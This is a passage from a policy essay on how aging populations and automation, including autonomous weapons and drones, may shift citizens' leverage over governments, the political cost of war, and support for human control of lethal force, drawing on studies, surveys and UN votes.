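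Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link the same year. Many oil states, including the Gulf monarchies, were autocracies before anyone drilled there, so comparing them with Sweden reveals little about oil's effect on democracy. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, some from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil or minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data in 2014 and found that oil did harm democracy after about 1980. In the 1970s many governments had taken over foreign oil companies and begun to collect the profits themselves.

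Oil now seems mainly to help existing autocrats stay in power. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and remains one. If AI revenue works the same way, it would threaten people in autocracies more than those in old democracies. The change after the 1970s also suggests that it matters who receives the money. A government that owned its country's AI companies would resemble a modern oil state more closely than one that taxed many private companies.

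Alaska shows how voters can treat income they do not work for. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In a 1999 vote, 83 percent of voters rejected spending some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Residents depended on the state for this income, and their votes helped protect it for decades but could not guarantee it.

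### Scarce people and replaceable people

An aging society complicates the argument about lost leverage, because scarce workers and soldiers become more valuable. After the Black Death killed a third or more of England's population, labourers demanded higher wages and eventually got them, despite a 1351 law capping pay. But in much of eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords gradually tied peasants to the land. Scarcity helps people who are free to leave, but a state or landlord with the power to stop people leaving may respond with force. Because conscription is compulsory, a shrinking cohort could face longer service instead of better treatment.

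South Korea has raised conscripts' pay sharply as its draft-age cohorts have shrunk. A conscript in the highest enlisted rank earned 216,000 won a month in 2017 and 1.5 million won (about $1,000) in 2025. The raise may have been more a response to young men's votes than to scarcity. Young men were important swing voters in the 2022 presidential election, when Yoon matched Lee Jae Myung's promise of 2 million won a month. Russia's rising signing bonuses are clearer evidence of scarcity, because the army has to compete for volunteers, but recruits have gained no say over the war.

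Suppose 100,000 people reach adulthood in a country each year, and there are 150,000 jobs for them in barracks, hospitals and factories. Each job is worth $60,000 a year to the employer, and because young people are scarce, employers will pay them almost that much. If 10,000 refuse to serve in the army, $600 million worth of work goes undone every year, which gives the government a good reason to listen to them.

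Suppose engineers then build a machine that can do any of these jobs for $20,000 a year. The cohort is as small as before, but nobody has to offer a young person more than about $20,000. If 10,000 refuse to serve, the government rents 10,000 machines. The most that people can demand depends on the alternatives:

most a person can demand ≈ the value of the work or the cost of a replacement, whichever is smaller

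Falling births push pay up towards this limit, and machines lower the limit.

Machines that can do only part of each job instead concentrate leverage in fewer people. If they do nine-tenths of the work, 15,000 people can keep all 150,000 jobs going. Each of those people can stop $600,000 worth of work by refusing, ten times as much as before. The other 85,000 young people have little work left to withhold.

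A small cohort may at first gain bargaining power because its members are scarce. But scarcity also gives employers and armies a reason to develop machines, as aging did in industry, and those machines may then weaken the cohort's position. In South Korea, the boys born in 2023 will turn 20 three years after the army's 2040 target for uncrewed systems. Recruits could then be scarcer than at any time in the country's modern history, but the army could also replace them more easily than ever before.

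### Engineers and companies

Machines need engineers, suppliers and operators, who can also refuse. Iran's government under the shah needed little from most taxpayers, but it depended on a few tens of thousands of oil workers. When they went on strike against the shah in late 1978, production fell from about 6 million barrels a day to around 1.5 million. The strike badly damaged the government, and within months the shah had fled. A state that relied on robots would have similar weak points at its chip factories, data centres and repair depots.

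Severini expects the companies, more than their workers, to hold this leverage. He notes that Ukraine's army relies on Palantir's software to track Russian positions. During the recent war with Iran, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which subscription the military needed to control its drones, and the cost of each drone doubled. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, denied Ukraine the use of Starlink in waters near Crimea. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms in a dispute over autonomous weapons.

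A government could respond by nationalising the companies, but Severini thinks this would destroy their value, which lies in their ability to keep innovating, because many of their staff would leave for competitors. Governments have other tools, however, including procurement, export licences and regulation, and they can set rival suppliers against each other. His argument is most convincing for small countries that rely on one foreign company, as Ukraine relied on Starlink. It is weaker for the United States or China, where the companies also need the government's permission to operate.

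Severini's answer to nationalisation also works against his main claim. If staff could ruin a company by leaving, the leverage belongs partly to them, and engineers are citizens too. Google left Project Maven because its employees protested. Davidson and colleagues foresee engineers losing this leverage as well, because a company that uses AI to build AI could replace those who might object. A handful of executives and officials would then hold nearly all of it.

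*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes two opposite dangers. A state could use AI to dominate society, or it could lose its authority to private organisations with more powerful AI. Citizens lose influence in both cases. Courts and elections can easily restrain a weak government, but they have little effect on a company that the government cannot control.

### Voters who have nothing else to withhold

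Pensioners are a test case for the idea that governments look after only the people they need. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, and they pay little tax on wages. Aging democracies still spend a large share of their budgets on them because they are numerous and they vote. If votes alone can protect people whose labour the state no longer needs, replacing soldiers and workers with machines should matter much less for how governments treat their citizens.

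The comparison somewhat overstates the power of votes. Pensioners can say that the state owes them something because they paid contributions for decades. Their children would have to support them if the state did not, and nearly every worker expects to grow old, so younger voters protect pensions as well. South Korea's older people vote at high rates, but about four in ten have incomes below half the national median, largely because the national pension system started only in 1988. A young person who had never had a job, in a country where few voters were young, would have a weaker claim.

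Votes might also protect people only for a while. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects institutions to cope well immediately after full automation and then deteriorate irreversibly, because people would no longer need anything from one another. Like the similar claim about ending the draft, this one is hard to test because decades of stability would not refute it.

A party that loses an election usually hands over power because it expects to win again, and because courts, officials and its own supporters would not accept a refusal. These reasons do not depend on how many soldiers the country has. Force becomes decisive when a leader breaks the rules and somebody has to remove him.

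In January 2025 South Korea's impeached president, Yoon, used his guards to block the police who came to arrest him. The Supreme Court has since upheld a seven-year sentence partly for this (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). When the police returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside. Machines that obeyed only Yoon would have kept blocking the gate, and the police would have had to fight their way in to carry out a judge's warrant.

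## Casualties, aging voters and the decision to go to war

Fear of how citizens will react to casualties can also restrain a government from starting a war. Some scholars expect this restraint to grow as societies age, because families with few children dread losing them. Others expect autonomous systems to weaken it, because a government that loses no soldiers has less to fear from voters. If both are right, autonomous systems could remove one of the reasons aging societies have for avoiding war.

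### Small families and the fear of losses

The American strategist Edward Luttwak made the argument about small families in the 1990s in *A Great Power Vacuum*, a comment in The Moscow Times. Families in the great powers of the past commonly had four to six children and often lost some to disease. In a family with two or three children, whose parents expect them all to survive, each child has "a larger share of the family's emotional economy". Luttwak concluded that no rich country with a low birth rate could act as a great power, because its people would not accept the losses. He cited the American retreat from Somalia after 18 soldiers died there. He also cited the pressure on Soviet commanders in Afghanistan to avoid casualties, which he took as proof that the effect did not depend on democracy.

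Russia's war in Ukraine is strong evidence against Luttwak's argument. Some 30 years after making it, he wrote in UnHerd that 14,453 Soviet soldiers had died in Afghanistan over almost a decade, and that fear of soldiers' mothers had kept Vladimir Putin from recalling two million reservists. But Putin did mobilize some of them, and more than 30 times as many Russian soldiers have died in this war as Soviet soldiers died in Afghanistan, even though Russian women now have about 1.4 children each, compared with about two in the 1980s.

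The Kremlin has, however, recruited much as Luttwak once advised Washington to. He suggested hiring foreign troops, on the model of Britain's Gurkhas or the French Foreign Legion, because their deaths would do politicians less political damage. Russia has filled its ranks with prisoners, foreigners and men who needed the money. A government that fears the reaction of bereaved families can therefore still go to war by changing who does the fighting, or by using robots.

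Family size also seems to matter less when an enemy invades. France had the lowest birth rate in Europe before 1914 and kept fighting after losing more than a million men. Ukrainian women had only about 1.2 children each when Russia invaded in 2022. Losses were also hard on parents with many children. Reason's *Soldier Baby of Mine* points out that the First World War devastated British and French families even though large families were still common. Luttwak's argument is more plausible for avoidable wars, which are the ones he had in mind.

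### The geriatric peace

The political scientist Mark Haas gives more weight to money. In *A Geriatric Peace?* (2007), he argued that aging would slow the growth of the other great powers and increase their spending on old people, leaving them unable to catch up with the United States. In *The Coming Pax Geriatrica* (2025), he extends the argument to war in general and expects aging states to have less money, fewer recruits and more voters who oppose using force.

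China's spending on pensions and health care rose from 4.4 percent of national income in 2009 to 8 percent in 2020, and Haas cites a projection of about 20 percent for 2050. He also reports a statistical finding that states become significantly less likely to start military disputes once social welfare exceeds 25 percent of the government's budget. Rich countries spent nearly 21 percent on old age, unemployment and income support in 2021, so many of them are close to that level.

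His evidence on public opinion is strongest for the United States. In surveys from the early 1960s to the mid-2000s, older Americans were consistently the most wary of using military force. Because different generations grew old during that period, age probably explains the pattern better than the experiences of any one generation. Chinese surveys from the 2010s also found older people less willing to send troops, but they cover too short a period to separate the effects of age from those of upbringing. South Korea may be an exception, since many older people there favour a harder line towards the North than the middle-aged do.

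Haas doubts that machines can make up for the missing recruits. Occupying territory and fighting insurgents take many people, and according to a 2022 congressional research report he cites, uncrewed aircraft are likely to need at least as many personnel as crewed ones. The Reaper's staffing supports him. But drones can save lives even if they need as many personnel, because their crews are not on board. His argument therefore applies to the claim that machines solve the shortage of soldiers, but not to the claim that they remove the fear of casualties.

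### What the cross-country study measured

Haas also helped to test the link between age and war statistically in *The Demographic Transition Theory of War* (Brooks, Brooks and colleagues, 2019), which examined conflicts between states from 1960 to 2001. Wars between states are rare, and Cincotta (2019) notes in *Article Review 126* that one standard list has only a little over 40 starting in those years. The researchers therefore also counted smaller clashes in which a state used force. For each pair of states, they recorded the age structure of the one with the younger population. They estimated how the risk of conflict changed with median age, fertility, life expectancy and the share of young adults.

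The risk of conflict peaked at a median age of about 20, with roughly four conflicts per 1,000 yearly observations. *Why Old Societies are the Most Peaceful* (2019), the researchers' summary, reports that the risk was a quarter to a third lower once the median age passed 30, life expectancy passed 75 and fertility fell below two. The chance of at least one conflict in 25 years would be about 10 percent at the peak rate and about 7 percent at the lower rate. Old societies are therefore safer on average, but their age does not guarantee peace.

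The study classifies each pair of states by its younger member, which creates a problem for anyone interested in drones. If an old, rich state attacked a young, poor one, the study would record the conflict under the victim's age. Its results therefore show mainly that two old societies seldom fight each other. Cincotta wanted to know the age of the older state in each pair, which would help show whether aging restrains attackers.

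Cincotta also thinks nobody can tell how much each proposed cause contributed to the decline. Since the early 1970s, countries have most often become stable liberal democracies at a median age of about 29, close to the point where the risk of conflict falls. Democracies rarely fight one another, so the decline the study found may be an effect of democracy rather than age. Cincotta suggests instead that age may account for some of the peace scholars credit to democracy.

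The study's data also end in 2001, when Japan, one of the world's oldest societies, had a median age of about 41. Japan's median age is now close to 50 and South Korea's is about 46, so both are older than any society in the data. The United States carried out its first strikes with armed Predator drones only in late 2001, so the study cannot show how old societies behave when they can attack without risking a pilot.

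### Russia, Ukraine and Iran

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the obvious counterexample, because the median age in both countries was about 40 and fertility was well below two children per woman. Before this invasion, the researchers had offered three explanations for Russia's earlier aggression, which Cincotta reviews. The first is that a low probability of war still allows some wars. The second is that many Russian men die in middle age, which slows the aging of the workforce and holds down pension costs. The third, which Cincotta finds dubious, is that a declining power may attack while it still can.

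The point about early deaths fits the study's criteria, since Russian life expectancy was about 70 in 2021, well below 75. The appeal to probability is correct but weak, because the same argument could be used to dismiss any single war as an exception. Haas adds that Russia's shortage of good soldiers has made the war harder to win, which may deter other aging states. Those states could also decide to buy more drones before they attack.

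The recent American war with Iran is harder to explain. Both countries have a median age above 30, life expectancy above 75 and fewer than two children per woman, so on all three measures they belong among the peaceful pairs.

Other writers expect aging to make the world more dangerous. CSIS's *The Graying of the Great Powers* concludes that demographic change brings growing security threats, and bne IntelliNews' *Why global population collapse will keep the wars coming* (2026) argues that states with shrinking populations are already turning to force. Haas accepts that leaders may fight early if they see their military strength declining, but he expects aging voters to hold them back. If he is right, anything that makes war more acceptable to those voters is especially dangerous in the years before a country's military-age cohorts collapse, which for China means before 2037.

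### Kant's hesitant citizens

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant gave the classic argument for why voters might prevent wars. He wrote that citizens whose consent the government needs will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his pleasures, such as banquets and hunts. Kant also opposed standing armies, because an army that is always ready makes war easier to start. Stockpiled autonomous weapons are just as ready, and they need no food or pay between wars.

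In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) tested whether personal risk changes decisions. They compared votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974 by legislators with draft-age sons and legislators with daughters of the same age. Having a son rather than a daughter is a matter of chance, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike. Legislators supported conscription in 58 percent of votes on average, but those with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to support it than those with daughters. Legislators were also 12.7 points more likely to vote for conscription a year after their youngest son became too old for the draft than a year before.

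These legislators seem to have been protecting their sons more than opposing war. On votes unrelated to the draft, they sided with the most warlike members of Congress as often as their colleagues did. The result also complicates Haas's argument. If self-interest restrains voters, a 75-year-old whose children are too old to serve should be more willing to go to war than a 45-year-old. Aging would then weaken the restraint Kant described, unless older people's general caution outweighs this effect.

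Ordinary Americans also become less willing to support a war when they might have to serve. *Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky, 2011) found in a survey experiment that a draft lowered support for a war, mainly because of self-interest. Peace Science Digest's *Military Draft, Inequality, and War Support* describes two similar experiments by Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen. In 2011 they asked Americans about sending troops to defend South Korea against a threatened North Korean invasion. Support fell if the mission required a draft, and partly recovered if respondents also read that the draft would share the burden more equally. The differences were statistically significant only among Democrats. In 2014, when the scenario was retaliation for a terrorist attack on an American base, a draft reduced support in both parties.

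### Do conscript armies fight less?

Margulies (2024), in *Drafting restraint*, studied 177 states between 1816 and 2011 and found that conscription by itself made no significant difference to how often they started disputes in which they used force. If a draft restrained voters, states with conscription should have started fewer. States with a larger share of their population in uniform started more. Based on conditions in 2011, he estimates the United States' chance of starting such a dispute in a given year at 22 percent with its volunteer army and 24.5 percent with a draft, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

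Margulies suggests that most drafts reach too few people to frighten voters. Denmark, for example, conscripted about 6.5 percent of the men in each cohort, and more than half of eligible Americans legally avoided service during the Vietnam War. In his model, conscript armies are more restrained than volunteer ones only when about 4 percent or more of the population serves. Few countries reach that level, and even South Korea, which drafts most of its young men, is far below it.

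States that expect to fight have more reason to draft people, which could hide a restraining effect of conscription. Even so, his results do not show the restraint on actual wars that the surveys suggest. Leaders may start conflicts even when voters dislike risking their children.

Conscription may change how governments fight. In 2005 the political scientist Joseph Vasquez reported that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties in military disputes than those with volunteer armies. He argued that conscripts come from a wider range of families, including influential ones, so leaders take more care with conscripts' lives. Margulies describes the later studies as mixed, with some finding the opposite and others no effect.

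The Vietnam War offers some support for Vasquez. Atkinson et al. report that until late 1969, when local boards chose who went, death rates were 32 percent higher in counties where elections were not close than in competitive ones. A national draft lottery then ended the government's ability to protect the voters it needed most. Deaths fell sharply, and the gap between the counties disappeared. President Richard Nixon had already begun withdrawing troops, which accounts for some of the fall but does not obviously explain why the gap closed.

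### How much drones change public support

If Kant was right, drones should raise support for war because they remove the danger to the attacker's own forces. Walsh and Schulzke (2015) tested this in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* with more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each participant read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied whether the attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and whether its purpose was to fight terrorists, punish a state that threatened oil shipments, stop mass killing or protect a government from overthrow.

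Participants expected the fewest American casualties from drones and the most from ground troops. For every purpose, they supported drone strikes more than ground attacks, but the differences were small. Average answers always fell between "somewhat disapprove" and "somewhat approve", and the gap in support between drones and troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. Support also depended on the purpose of the attack and was highest for counterterrorism. When the aim was to stop mass killing, participants preferred piloted aircraft to drones.

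A small shift in support can be decisive if the country is evenly divided. If drones add five points, a war with 47 percent support gains a majority, but one with 35 percent does not. The experiment may understate the effect of a long war, because participants judged a proposal and saw no actual deaths. In all 12 stories, the United States was attacking a distant country that was unlikely to strike back at American cities.

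Walsh and Schulzke expect autonomy to add little, since the pilots of large drones are already safe. Reaper crews do work thousands of kilometres from the fighting, but Ukraine's small-drone teams work close enough to the front for Russian drones to attack them, so software that replaced these pilots would save lives.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, predict a much larger effect. They argue that a strong state could attack a weak one with little protest at home because few of its own people would die. Two equal powers could start small clashes more readily, and some would escalate. Weak states that could not kill the attacker's soldiers might turn to terrorism against its civilians. Better weapons would worsen the problem by lowering the attacker's losses further. Total deaths could also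 rise even if each war killed fewer people. If machines halved the deaths per war but tripled the number of wars, the total would rise by half.

This argument is theoretical, and survey evidence suggests a weaker effect, but some history supports it. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat, and The American Conservative describes such brief, low-casualty operations as suited to a "postmodern" society that will no longer accept the losses of prolonged combat. The United States later carried out drone strikes for years in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where it would probably not have sent an army.

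### If machines remove the fear of losses

Together, the two arguments lead to the prediction that machines should change the behaviour of old societies more than that of young ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose voters support a war if its total burden on them is below 10.

| Society | Own dead | Money, retaliation and other costs | Total | Support war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, with soldiers | 3 | 6 | 9 | Yes |
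| Old, with soldiers | 7 | 6 | 13 | No |
| Old, with machines | 1 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| Old, with machines and a strained budget | 1 | 10 | 11 | No |

The young society would have fought anyway, so machines don't change its decision. In the old society, they turn a majority against war into a majority for it, unless the war's other harms and expenses are great enough. The effect of machines in aging countries therefore depends largely on whether voters there mainly fear losing soldiers.

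Money is one reason aging societies may stay reluctant to go to war even when robots replace soldiers. Slow growth and pension costs would remain, as would most of the costs on Kant's list. Cheap drones weaken the financial restraint, but a long war would still compete with pensions for funding.

Voters also care about deaths on the other side. Walsh and Schulzke cite an earlier experiment by Walsh in which expected civilian deaths reduced support for drone strikes more than expected military casualties did. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In that case, having no pilot on board made escalation less likely.

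Retaliation matters most in the countries this argument is about. Around half of South Koreans live in or near Seoul, within range of North Korean artillery or rockets, and Chinese and North Korean missiles can reach all of Japan. Either government could fight entirely with robots and still lose thousands of civilians. The experiments on drones and the draft used American participants, who could picture a war that happened somewhere else. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments in South Korea and Japan, using scenarios in which the enemy strikes back, to find out whether the results hold there.

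South Korea and Japan also want most of their machines for repelling an attack. A defender that expects light losses may be quicker to resist, which should discourage an invader. But soldiers deter attacks partly because they can die. North Korea knows that killing hundreds of the roughly 28,500 American troops in South Korea would make it hard for Washington to stay out of the war. Destroying a thousand drones would put much less pressure on an American president.

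Leaders can also use drones to provoke an adversary. South Korea has one of the lowest birth rates in the world and a nuclear-armed neighbour, but the drones that President Yoon sent over Pyongyang in 2024 put no pilot at risk. South Korean voters could not weigh the danger beforehand, because they first heard of the flights from North Korea.

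## Does a shortage of soldiers weaken support for human control?

Ministries and commanders write most of the rules on human control of weapons, so voters may have as little say over them as South Koreans had over the drone flights to Pyongyang. The sixth premise is that governments running short of soldiers will loosen those rules.

### Reasons to loosen control and reasons to keep it

An army short of people can give its operators less time to approve each attack without changing the rules. It can also let a commander approve attacks within an area for a set period instead of approving each target. Both changes look like ordinary staffing decisions, so outsiders may never hear of them.

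Commanders may also accept less oversight to save soldiers. Suppose the enemy is jamming all radio links around a village. A commander can send a platoon and expect to lose five soldiers, or send drones that choose their own targets and run a small risk of hitting a family's car. An army that can replace five soldiers in a week might send the platoon. If replacements take three months, the commander has a much stronger reason to send the drones, which would shift the risk from the soldiers to the family.

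If a rival removes human approval and strikes seconds faster, a large army may be able to absorb the extra losses while it adapts, but a small one may not. On this argument, a shortage of soldiers adds to the pressure to remove human approval but does not cause it, because a large army would also want to match its rival's speed.

A shortage of soldiers can also strengthen support for human control. A weapon that sometimes attacks its own side does more harm to an army that cannot replace its dead, so commanders with few soldiers have good reason to distrust unpredictable software. South Korea and Japan would also fight mainly on or near their own territory, where the civilians at risk are their own voters.

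Other restraints do not depend on the number of recruits. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members, including South Korea, Japan, Germany and Ukraine, to check whether any new weapon would break international law. Alliances are another restraint, because South Korean and Japanese forces plan to fight alongside Americans and have to agree with them on who may fire at what. That restraint is only as strong as the American rules, which Washington can loosen regardless of South Korea's birth rate.

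### Age and votes at the United Nations

If a shortage of soldiers weakened support for human control, aging states should be less willing to back international limits on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly has voted on these weapons every year since 2023. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to create a forum to discuss them. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

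A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The resolution stressed "the role of humans in the use of force" and urged states to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

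The table shows these votes alongside median age, the age that divides a population in half. The ages are rounded UN estimates for 2025. A state marked "yes" may have missed the vote, because the published lists include only opponents and abstainers. Nine of the 193 members missed the vote in 2024 and 16 missed it in 2025.

| State | Median age | 2024 | 2025 | Position on a binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
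| Japan | 50 | Yes | Yes | Wants rules that the major powers also accept |
| South Korea | 46 | Yes | Yes | Backs non-binding principles |
| Germany | 46 | Yes | Yes | Would ban some systems and regulate the rest |
| Austria | 44 | Yes | Yes | Leads the campaign for a treaty |
| Ukraine | 42 | Abstained | Yes | No clear commitment |
| China | 40 | Abstained | Abstained | Has backed a ban on a narrowly defined class |
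| Russia | 40 | No | No | Opposed |
| United States | 39 | Yes | No | Opposed, prefers voluntary norms |
| India | 29 | Abstained | Yes | Has called a treaty premature |
| Pakistan | 21 | Yes | Yes | Has called for a ban since 2013 |

In 2025 the five oldest of the ten states all voted yes, and the three states that did not were among the five youngest. That is the opposite of what the sixth premise predicts. But if three of the ten had withheld their support at random, all three would have been among the five youngest one time in twelve. Replacing Ukraine with Poland, which is about as old and abstained in both years, would break the pattern.

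Ten states are too few to separate the effect of age from the effects of other factors that vary with it. The five oldest are all democracies that depend on American support or have close ties to the United States, while China, Russia and the United States have the largest weapons programs. Median age is also a poor measure of a shortage of soldiers. Israel has a median age of about 29 and a high birth rate, yet its army said in 2025 that it lacked about 12,000 soldiers, after a long war in which most ultra-Orthodox men did not serve. China is aging but has far more recruits than it needs.

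A government can support a treaty on autonomous weapons for reasons other than keeping people in control. Pakistan, for example, may want a ban partly because India could build better ones. A government can also reject a treaty and still require its own soldiers to approve each attack.

Changes between the two votes are more informative than a single vote, because a country's age structure barely changes in a year. The United States went from yes to no after a change of president. In 2024 the abstainers included Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). All six are aging states on or near the front with Russia. Only Poland still abstained in 2025, although the other five had no more young men than before, so the 2024 abstentions are weaker evidence for the sixth premise than they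 look.

The wording of the two resolutions may explain the shift. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York, outside the Geneva forum where states had discussed these weapons for a decade. The 2025 resolution called on the Geneva forum to finish its work. Some governments may have objected more to the new venue than to limits on the weapons.

### The Geneva talks

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but decide by consensus, so one state can stop an agreement. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners hoped that the convention's review conference in November would open treaty negotiations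 based on the text.

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the UN arms conference because of a dispute over observers' rights. The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The expert group will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

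The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia said that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The Swiss government called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

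The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Russia and Israel were both short of soldiers and at war or just out of one, so the shortage may have played some part in their positions. But it doesn't explain Russia's record well, because Russia had already resisted binding rules for years before 2022, while it still had enough soldiers for the wars it was fighting. All three countries also make and export advanced weapons, which is reason enough to oppose limits.

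### What the national rules require

A government's rules on human control are a better test of its support than its votes, because its army has to follow the rules. If the sixth premise is right, we would expect governments that are short of soldiers to loosen these rules, and their officials to sometimes give the shortage as the reason.

Japan is the clearest case because its defence ministry says openly that it needs machines because it cannot find enough people. The ministry's first basic policy on AI, published in July 2024, gave population decline as a reason to use AI for tasks including target detection. It also said that AI should support human judgment and that human involvement remained essential.

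The ministry's guidelines of June 2025 turned this into a procedure for research and development. Officials first sort AI-equipped weapons by risk. A system is high-risk if the AI strongly affects its destructive power, for example by identifying targets for a missile. High-risk projects then go through a legal and policy review, which bars the development of lethal weapons that operate without human involvement. Finally, technical experts check whether operators can understand the system and whether responsibility stays with people.

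Japan therefore tightened its written rules while its forces were shrinking. In 2019 its foreign ministry had already told the Geneva talks that weapons with some autonomy could save manpower and reduce human error as long as meaningful human control remained. On this view, an army can replace a weapon's crew with software and still have a person make the decisions.

However, the guidelines cover how weapons are developed, not how commanders must use them. "Human involvement" could mean approving every strike or only launching the mission. The ministry wrote the guidelines itself, so it can revise them without a vote in parliament. The revised security documents could show whether the same limits apply to the plan for tens of thousands of drones.

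**South Korea's** position has been less settled. In 2015 its diplomats told the Geneva talks that they were wary of weapons that remove meaningful human control, because of malfunctions, ethical concerns and gaps in accountability. In 2022 the defence ministry's schedule for military AI ended in a stage labelled "full autonomy", and the ministry justified the wider reform partly by the falling number of conscripts. This is the closest any of these governments has come to linking a shortage of soldiers with less human control, although the "full autonomy" stage included tools that only advise commanders.

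Since then South Korea has continued to endorse human responsibility abroad. It hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration that people remain responsible for weapons that use AI. South Korea, Germany and Ukraine, which were all short of soldiers, signed it, while China and the United States did not. The declaration is not binding, so signing it required little of them. The planned defence AI act will be a stricter test of support for human control, because it could require a person to approve lethal force, and lawmakers would have to give reasons for leaving that out.

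The United States issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but do not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before a company develops them or the military fields them.

The revision came after the US Army missed its 2022 recruiting target by about 15,000 people, or a quarter. The Pentagon still kept the central phrase, and it attributed the revision to changes in technology and in its own organisation.

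One new exemption does fit the sixth premise in a small way. Under the 2012 directive, supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases did not need the senior review. The 2023 version extended this exemption to those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, as long as the weapons attack objects and not people. An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to operate its guns, so a navy that removes the crew has a reason to let the ship defend itself. An army or navy that replaces people with machines may need more such exemptions, even if no official ever mentions a shortage.

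These rules do not show what soldiers do. Ukraine's government may endorse human responsibility in a declaration while a drone team under fire lets its software finish an attack. In a war, the number of targets that operators refuse and the seconds they spend on each target would reveal more than a directive does, but armies do not publish those figures.

### What people in nine countries think

Governments that want to loosen human control may face public resistance. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 adults early that year, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries. The polling company Ipsos recruited them online, using quotas for age, gender and region.

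Participants rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". In three, AI searched satellite images for supply routes, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications, but did not attack anyone. In two others, AI helped people attack by identifying targets for air strikes or suggesting attack options during combat. In the sixth, an AI-controlled defence system found and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

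Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country. Its average rating across the nine countries was 4.5, compared with 5.1 for the other five uses. The table orders the countries by approximate median age.

| Country | Median age | Other five uses | Autonomous killing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 48 | 5.08 | 4.65 | 0.43 |
| Spain | 46 | 5.21 | 4.87 | 0.34 |
| Germany | 46 | 5.01 | 4.15 | 0.86 |
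| Taiwan | 45 | 5.35 | 5.06 | 0.29 |
| Finland | 43 | 4.91 | 4.22 | 0.69 |
| France | 42 | 5.10 | 4.42 | 0.68 |
| United Kingdom | 40 | 4.77 | 3.89 | 0.88 |
| China | 40 | 5.46 | 4.98 | 0.48 |
| United States | 39 | 5.01 | 4.31 | 0.70 |

Three of the four oldest countries, Italy, Spain and Taiwan, accept autonomous killing more readily than most. Germany is just as old but is the second most sceptical. Across all nine countries, the correlation between median age and support for autonomous killing is about 0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Translation could also explain some of the differences between national averages, so small gaps are weak evidence of real disagreement.

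National age structure could explain little of the variation in support for military AI, because only about 5 percent of that variation was between countries. The rest was between people in the same country.

Jungherr and colleagues found that older participants supported military AI slightly more than younger ones with similar attitudes, gender and education. The difference between a 70-year-old and a 20-year-old was about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale. An older electorate might therefore be marginally more permissive, although this result combines all six uses and does not isolate autonomous killing.

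General opinions about AI mattered much more than age. People who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to support its military use, and so were people who thought force was sometimes necessary. People who worried about the risks of AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because some want their own army to have any technology that a rival might use. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were also more supportive. These findings suggest that a threat would make the public more accepting of military AI sooner than a shortage of soldiers would.

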